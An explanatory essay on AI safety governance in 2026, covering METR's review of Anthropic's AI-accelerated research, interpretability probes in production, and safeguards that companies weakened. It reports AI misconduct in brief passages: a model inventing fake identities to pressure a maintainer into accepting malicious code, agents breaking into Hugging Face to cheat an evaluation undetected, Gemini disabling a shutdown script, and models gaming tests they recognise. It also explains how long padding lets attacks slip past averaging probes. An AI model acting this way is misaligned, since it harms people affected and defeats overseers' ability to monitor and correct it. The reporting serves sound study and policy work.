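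The data METR received covered several stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models made it untenable to claim that progress had jumped once and then carried on as before, a claim one could still make from the public models alone.

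METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

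Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability uncertain.

METR's objection from May looks right in hindsight. METR found a doubling even though AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anyone waiting for full automation as the warning sign would have missed the doubling.

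In August, Anthropic publicly rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is noticed that the company was less confident than before because models were scoring close to the maximum on its best tests. METR also reviewed this assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

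Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold in its frontier safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's public report said that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version METR read was less firm, with a central estimate just below two and a concession that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

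The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was arithmetically defensible but misleading about how close the company was. Readers of the public report could not have known this. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company had already warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall pace rather than observations of current models. METR's assessment may have hastened that statement, though the earlier warning suggests that Anthropic was already moving toward making it.

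### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

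The reason Anthropic gave fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. A company that fears an AI race and a company that only wants to stay ahead would both avoid publishing a method that makes rivals faster. The same ambiguity arose with its defences against copying. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, so readers know that something important is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see.

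Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. That division would have been direct evidence on whether commercial work crowds out safety work, as the multitask model predicts. Brinsa points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the assessment rests on records and interviews.

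Someone else could check the hidden evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A less dramatic option would be to have a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, review the evidence and see whether it reaches METR's conclusion.

### The certificate and the assessment

Anthropic already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when METR found the February report's reasoning inadequate, and that finding need not have put the certificate at risk. A management-system auditor would check that Anthropic had a procedure for assessing risks, that someone was responsible for it and that the company acted on criticism. Publishing a risk report and inviting METR to criticise it would count in Anthropic's favour.

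A purchasing officer who relied on the certificate in November 2026 would have learned that Anthropic manages AI in an organised way, but not that its models were improving about twice as fast, that AI was probably the main cause, or that the company had plausibly passed its own warning line months earlier. That information wouldn't have helped the officer decide whether Claude could handle invoices, so procurement is unlikely to produce the assessment, however many buyers demand audits.

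The ISO certificate has some advantages over METR's work. A company can't edit an ISO auditor's verdict the way Anthropic could edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1. Many firms can carry out the ISO audit, while METR's work needs rare expertise and the developer's permission.

### Can METR say no?

Anthropic began giving METR staff what it called employee-like access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them would work from Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Dario Amodei had compared such arrangements to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

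The comparison annoyed the blogger SE Gyges, who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks the staff, the independence and above all the authority to be one, because Anthropic can revoke its access at will. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote that financial accounting standards would probably require METR to withdraw.

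Gyges went further and called the plan so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Showing that METR is being used as a substitute for a regulator would require a case where a lawmaker or company cited METR's presence as a reason to do without one. Gyges' points about authority hold without such a case. METR conceded in November that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer. The employee declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

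METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer who depends on a company for access can still criticise it. METR publicly called the February argument inadequate and then disputed whether Anthropic had stayed below its threshold. The terms of review have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed this review of its August report altogether, although the company redacted nothing. Outsiders still can't see which disputes METR chose not to pursue.

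METR has worked with Anthropic's rivals, which suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company that wants such reviews. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined it in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act without authorisation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that the companies had made no important redactions beyond those the report noted. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but that METR hadn't verified this. METR also lists Amazon as a past partner, but not xAI. These companies volunteered, even though the findings would do little to help them sell their products. Fear of regulation, concern among their own staff and real worry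 about the risk could each explain why they took part.

### Governments change the name

Two governments reframed their AI testing bodies in 2025. Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement made the growth argument in its title, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central to the institute's remit, but it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

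Under its new name, the institute kept loss of control in its research agenda, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In 2026, one of its cybersecurity tests unintentionally produced an example of the problem. Bot Mutiny reported that Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, and that the institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. Overall, Britain added product problems such as fraud and dropped a topic in AI ethics, but kept its work on catastrophic risks.

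The United States made a deeper change in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties also included examining foreign AI systems for back doors and hostile influence, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

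Loss of control didn't appear in Lutnick's announcement, and it is hard to fit under the word "demonstrable" because nobody can demonstrate it in advance. The AI Action Plan, published the next month, kept the subject in American policy by proposing a research programme on interpretability and control in which the centre would take part, but that is weaker than including it in the centre's remit. When the centre evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September, it looked mainly at their performance, their security and their repetition of Chinese government positions.

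It is hard to say whether the American renaming was a loss, because the institute might otherwise have closed. The new administration had revoked the previous president's order on AI safety, and the institute's staff had reason to fear for their jobs. The centre has a narrower purpose now, but it still has experts who can examine a model for weapons knowledge, and it examined Fable 5's safeguards in 2026. Britain's institute shows that a security justification doesn't have to exclude work on loss of control. The people running it already wanted to do that work and kept the budget for it.

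## Has interpretability found paying uses, and did they change it?

Interpretability has found paying uses, mainly in cheap detectors for things a developer or customer can name in advance, such as hacking requests or leaked phone numbers. Researchers had hoped to find hidden aims in models that behave well, which is harder. Commercial demand favours the simpler detectors, but Google DeepMind's researchers turned to them more because of disappointing test results than because of sales pressure.

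### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A probe is a detector that reads these activations. Researchers train it on activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless, finding the weights that best separate the two.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each token has only two activations, and that the probe doubles the first and subtracts the second. A prompt has three tokens with activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), so the tokens score 1, 3 and 5, an average of 3. The probe subtracts a constant, here 1, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

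p = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 1)) = 0.88

With an alarm threshold of 0.8, the probe flags the prompt. If an attacker hides the same three tokens among 97 harmless ones that each score 0, the average falls to 0.09, p falls to 0.29, and the probe misses the attack. A probe that averages each run of three neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average would still give p = 0.88.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had this problem with real prompts. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the hacking requests the researchers had hidden in very long prompts full of code. A more elaborate probe that used windows of ten tokens missed 3%.

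A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number measures a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. Dario Amodei gives "genres of music that express discontent" as an example. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total at best. Because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for, researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would reveal dangers they hadn't thought of.

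### Brain scans and mortgages

Interpretability's original aim was safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering language models would help explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* combined this aim with a business case. He worried that training might produce models that deceive people and seek power. He wrote that behavioural tests can't reliably find deceit, just as asking people whether they are terrorists can't reliably find terrorists. He wanted a "brain scan" that would probably detect lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, and he expected Anthropic to make such scans part of testing its most capable models. The company aimed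 for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei's business case for interpretability was that companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. The law also requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more in it. He was using the business case partly to get rivals to fund the research.

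The two uses have different requirements, though. A lender needs a reason that a regulator will accept for refusing a particular applicant. A tool that correctly identified the income and debts behind nearly every decision would meet that need, but it could miss an aim that affects the model's behaviour only in rare situations. The best-documented customer uses since the essay are filters and debugging tools, and none of them explains a lending decision.

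### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained ordinary probes on a model's activations, and other probes on the features a sparse autoencoder found in those activations. The training set had 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The team expected a probe based on a few meaningful features to handle new attacks better, because it couldn't rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

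Instead, ordinary probes did better, and were nearly perfect even on the new examples. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which suggests that relevant information had been lost. The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental patterns, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets, which the team removed before the comparison. Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing these results and similar failures elsewhere.

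Other researchers had also been disappointed by sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched them even at spotting bad data. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their confirmation wasn't fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, co-wrote the paper. A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

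The DeepMind team made a broader change in December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead judge its work by measurable tasks that stand in for problems with future AI, and try the simplest methods first. It said it changed course because progress on the old goal had been slow and newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

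Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Google wanted cheap monitoring for Gemini, and four of the eight people who wrote the March report later helped develop Gemini's probes. At the end of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. But employees would probably deny this in public even if it were true.

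The team's choice of research is better evidence. It planned to study models trained to deceive, hidden goals and resistance to shutdown, which would do little to sell Gemini. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it was told that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. The researchers concluded from its written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. It always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown did. The team also supported "applied interpretability", such as monitoring for today's misuse, but didn't treat it as its own goal.

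So researchers moved away from sparse autoencoders mostly because the scientific results were disappointing. Commercial needs may have influenced what came next, since the tests had shown that probes were accurate and needed little compute, and Google had an immediate use for them.

The new programme could distort research even without customers. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the work that survives will be what beats simpler methods, rather than what produces understanding. The multitask model predicts the same, because it is easier to measure whether a detector beats its rivals than whether anyone understands a model better. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The team agreed that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but thought too many already preferred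 to do so.

### Probes in production

Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of the service, while a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as that check. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected.

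| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories missed | 42% | 21% |

Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors overall than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margin of error was wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

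The rule for choosing the probe's threshold gave one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten points of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, this weighting can still put catching them ahead of customers' convenience. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false alarms.

Reflection AI, another model developer, built a cybersecurity probe for its Beam model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same text. The researchers set both to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult sample. The alignment tax is small. The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding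 sessions, and with 64 people using Beam at once, it slowed the model's output by 0.6% when the probe had an extra processor to itself and by 4.8% when it shared one.

The probe also caught most of a set of recorded attacks that had got past Beam's other defences, reducing the attackers' estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers hadn't known about the probe, so this result doesn't show how well it would work against attackers who knew about it.

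Anthropic's classifier system also includes a probe, as Cunningham and colleagues described, and Alfano and colleagues list one from OpenAI. Their list, which isn't meant to be complete, includes none from Meta or xAI. So several competitors have adopted or developed the same method, as the alignment windfall theory predicts for a cheap safeguard. But Reflection AI trained its probe on more than a million labelled passages about cybersecurity, and says that covering biological weapons would take suitable data, clear policies and separate tests. A company that sells mostly to programmers has much more commercial reason to do this work for hacking than for pathogens.

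### Selling interpretability to other companies

Goodfire, a startup backed by Anthropic and other investors, sells interpretability tools. Its most detailed account of a customer using them is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which it wrote with staff from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents, so Goodfire trained probes on features from a sparse autoencoder to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Goodfire says the probes were 10 to 500 times cheaper than language-model checks of similar accuracy, and that this was the first known business use of sparse autoencoders to filter a language model's traffic.

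These are a vendor's claims, but Goodfire also reported a result that weakens its case for probes. A small conventional model trained for this one task matched the probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire conceded that some customers should use such a model instead, but argued that probes are easier to extend because a company can add a new detector without retraining its existing ones.

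The sparse autoencoder, used here to protect private data, beat ordinary probes. It had not done so in Google DeepMind's tests, and the safety team there had given up on using it to detect harmful intent. Goodfire suggested several reasons for the different result, including the Japanese text and the difference between the artificial training messages and customers' real ones. The advantage disappeared on English text alone.

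This use provides almost no protection against a model with hidden aims. Goodfire's probes read the activations of a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processes the user's message. They don't examine the agent that Rakuten's customers talk to, so they would work equally well if that agent were deceiving people. This use is clearly narrower than what Elhage and colleagues wanted from interpretability, though Rakuten would have had little reason to buy a search for hidden aims instead.

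Debugging is closer to the original aim. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire used this material to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Developers have a reason to pay for that, and the same method might help them find the source of a dangerous tendency. Debugging with interpretability can also make models more capable, which people worried about faster AI progress would consider a drawback. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, cites researchers who used an interpretability method in 2013 to find a record-setting image classifier.

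### Looking for unknown problems

Some of Goodfire's later work is much more relevant to loss of control. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) announced probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. It opens with an incident from that July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. At least three of the researchers behind it had also worked on the Rakuten project. This somewhat supports Hobbhahn's hope that commercial safety tools will transfer to more dangerous problems, though it doesn't show that Rakuten's business made the later work possible.

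The incidents may also have led OpenAI, a much larger potential customer, to consider buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. If the breaches were the reason, a failure of control had created commercial demand for interpretability. But OpenAI may also have wanted particular people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

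Even a reward-hacking probe is designed to detect a kind of behaviour researchers have already described. Reflection AI also left open whether its probe would work against a model that tried to evade it, which is the case that matters most for detecting hidden aims.

The best-known use of interpretability before a release is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned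 behaviour rose to about 8%.

A customer who saw only the first result would have thought the model was safer than it was, so this work contributed to safety, and no sale depended on it. But it is limited evidence. The direction might also have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this, but considers today's alignment tests highly contrived. Researchers had also predicted for years that models would learn to recognise tests, so they knew what to look for. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple pair of prompts.

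Experiments with planted problems come closer to testing whether interpretability can find something unknown. In one that Amodei describes, a team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team pointed out a weakness in a similar exercise on hidden goals. The investigators had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the winning methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a model developed a hidden goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

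A newer method, the Jacobian lens, describes a model's activations by their average effect on what the model writes later. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, its developers argue that a model has a small working memory for deliberate reasoning, and that hidden objectives and awareness of tests show up there before they affect any output. The lens would then be useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But they also found much automatic processing outside this working memory, so the lens might not reveal an aim that affects the model only through that processing.

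## What happens to safeguards that no customer asks for?

In the best-documented cases, when safeguards that no customer had asked for looked expensive to keep, companies loosened or dropped them. OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power for research on controlling superintelligence, but people familiar with the work say the researchers never got it. OpenAI later stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could block a release, and Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. In one exception, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the American government could use its models, and lost government business as a result.

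### OpenAI's promise of compute

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), the company warned in its announcement that a superintelligence might seek to kill or enslave people, and admitted that it had no way to stop one from going rogue. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

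That wording allows OpenAI to give the team much less than a fifth of its compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. A fifth of that, spread evenly over four years, is 5 units a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team would get 5% of the company's compute in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

Half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that the company never gave the team the compute it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, relying on TechCrunch's reporting, linked the missing compute to the departure of several members, including Leike. Leike wrote on social media that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products"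 and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He had a grievance but also direct knowledge, and his account matches Fortune's. Fortune's sources were anonymous, so the two accounts may not be independent.

OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts company-wide, and presented this as the same promise it had made the previous July. The August promise seemed more generous in one respect, since it appeared to cover current computing power and not just what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. But OpenAI could meet much of it by running safety classifiers on ChatGPT, while the original promise was for work on a problem no customer had.

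Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation, because chips the team used couldn't also serve ChatGPT's users. There was also a conflict inside the company. Sutskever, the team's most senior defender, had lost much of his influence after he voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have made a comparable public promise of compute.

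### Persuasion leaves the list

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, came out in December 2023 and covered four kinds of dangerous ability: cyberattacks, autonomy, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category, and the policy allowed it to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release.

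In February 2025, worries about persuasion led OpenAI to keep the model behind deep research, a tool that writes long reports from online sources, out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk. In April, it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Under the new text, OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

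OpenAI said it made the change because the framework should focus on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify, a risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. This is a respectable argument, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune at the time that the change was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue.

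Persuasive writing is worth money to advertisers and sales teams, and restrictions on political campaigning don't affect them. The change also replaced a test that could stop a launch with rules that OpenAI enforces mostly after launch. That is substitution if the test was workable. But Google DeepMind also sells models that write persuasively, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its frontier safety policy. Either the two companies' researchers disagreed about the danger, or Google was responding to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which two months earlier had listed manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI signed the code too, so it had to consider manipulation in Europe regardless of what its own framework covered.

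### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic (2023) promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also refused to excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals' models were equally dangerous, because that could lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

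Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which the company widened in October 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could at first loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. After the change, it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This weakened the commitment 16 months before critics accused Anthropic of dropping it. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes 11 changes from October 2024, but not this one.

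Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Assess the risk and explain any decision to continue; delay only in two situations |
| If rivals are just as dangerous | No excuse in 2023, except in an extreme emergency; a possible excuse from 2024 | A possible excuse, which the board and the company's oversight trust must approve if it plays a major role |
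| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for later safeguards | Requirements tied to capability levels | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments" |
| Existing defences against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, at the same strength or better |

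Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one, or soon will, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must match them. The first promise applies when a delay would lose the fewest customers to rivals, and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second condition is hard to meet because a single careless competitor breaks it. With five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of good safeguards, it would hold only about a third of the time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

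Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The political climate had turned against regulation. Tests had been less conclusive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

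Anthropic also argued that some of its higher requirements might be impossible for it to meet alone. It cited the example of RAND's SL5, a standard for protecting models from the most capable governments, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was SL4, one level lower. SL4 may also be out of reach for a company growing this fast, but RAND's assessment of SL5 doesn't show that it is.

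Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company was basically abandoning hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, read the change as a warning about the technology. He told TIME, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

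The new text mattered within nine months, when Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The 2025 policy had much the same threshold, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to have security against theft by governments, pause, or use the policy's escape clause. Version 3.0 instead calls for risk reports, work towards the public goals, and outside review of any report with significant redactions. A pause in November would have interrupted preparations for selling shares to the public, though nobody can know whether the old policy would have led to one.

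### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares has to describe its safety policies to people who mostly want to know what those policies will cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, presents safety as part of the company's identity on its first pages. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

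This structure makes it harder for outside shareholders to demand that Anthropic cut an unprofitable safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the company will protect the safeguard. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, more than four times as many as in Meta's. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also says its models have become better at concealing their objectives and getting around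 some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

Mills called the filing unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thought it greatly played down the danger. Mowshowitz noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic puts little emphasis on its willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions are fair, since the filing includes dangers that few companies would mention, but its phrase "could pose" is much milder than Dario Amodei's own estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors and wanted a second kind of prospectus for them. This omission is as much a fault in the requirements of securities law as in Anthropic's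 filing.

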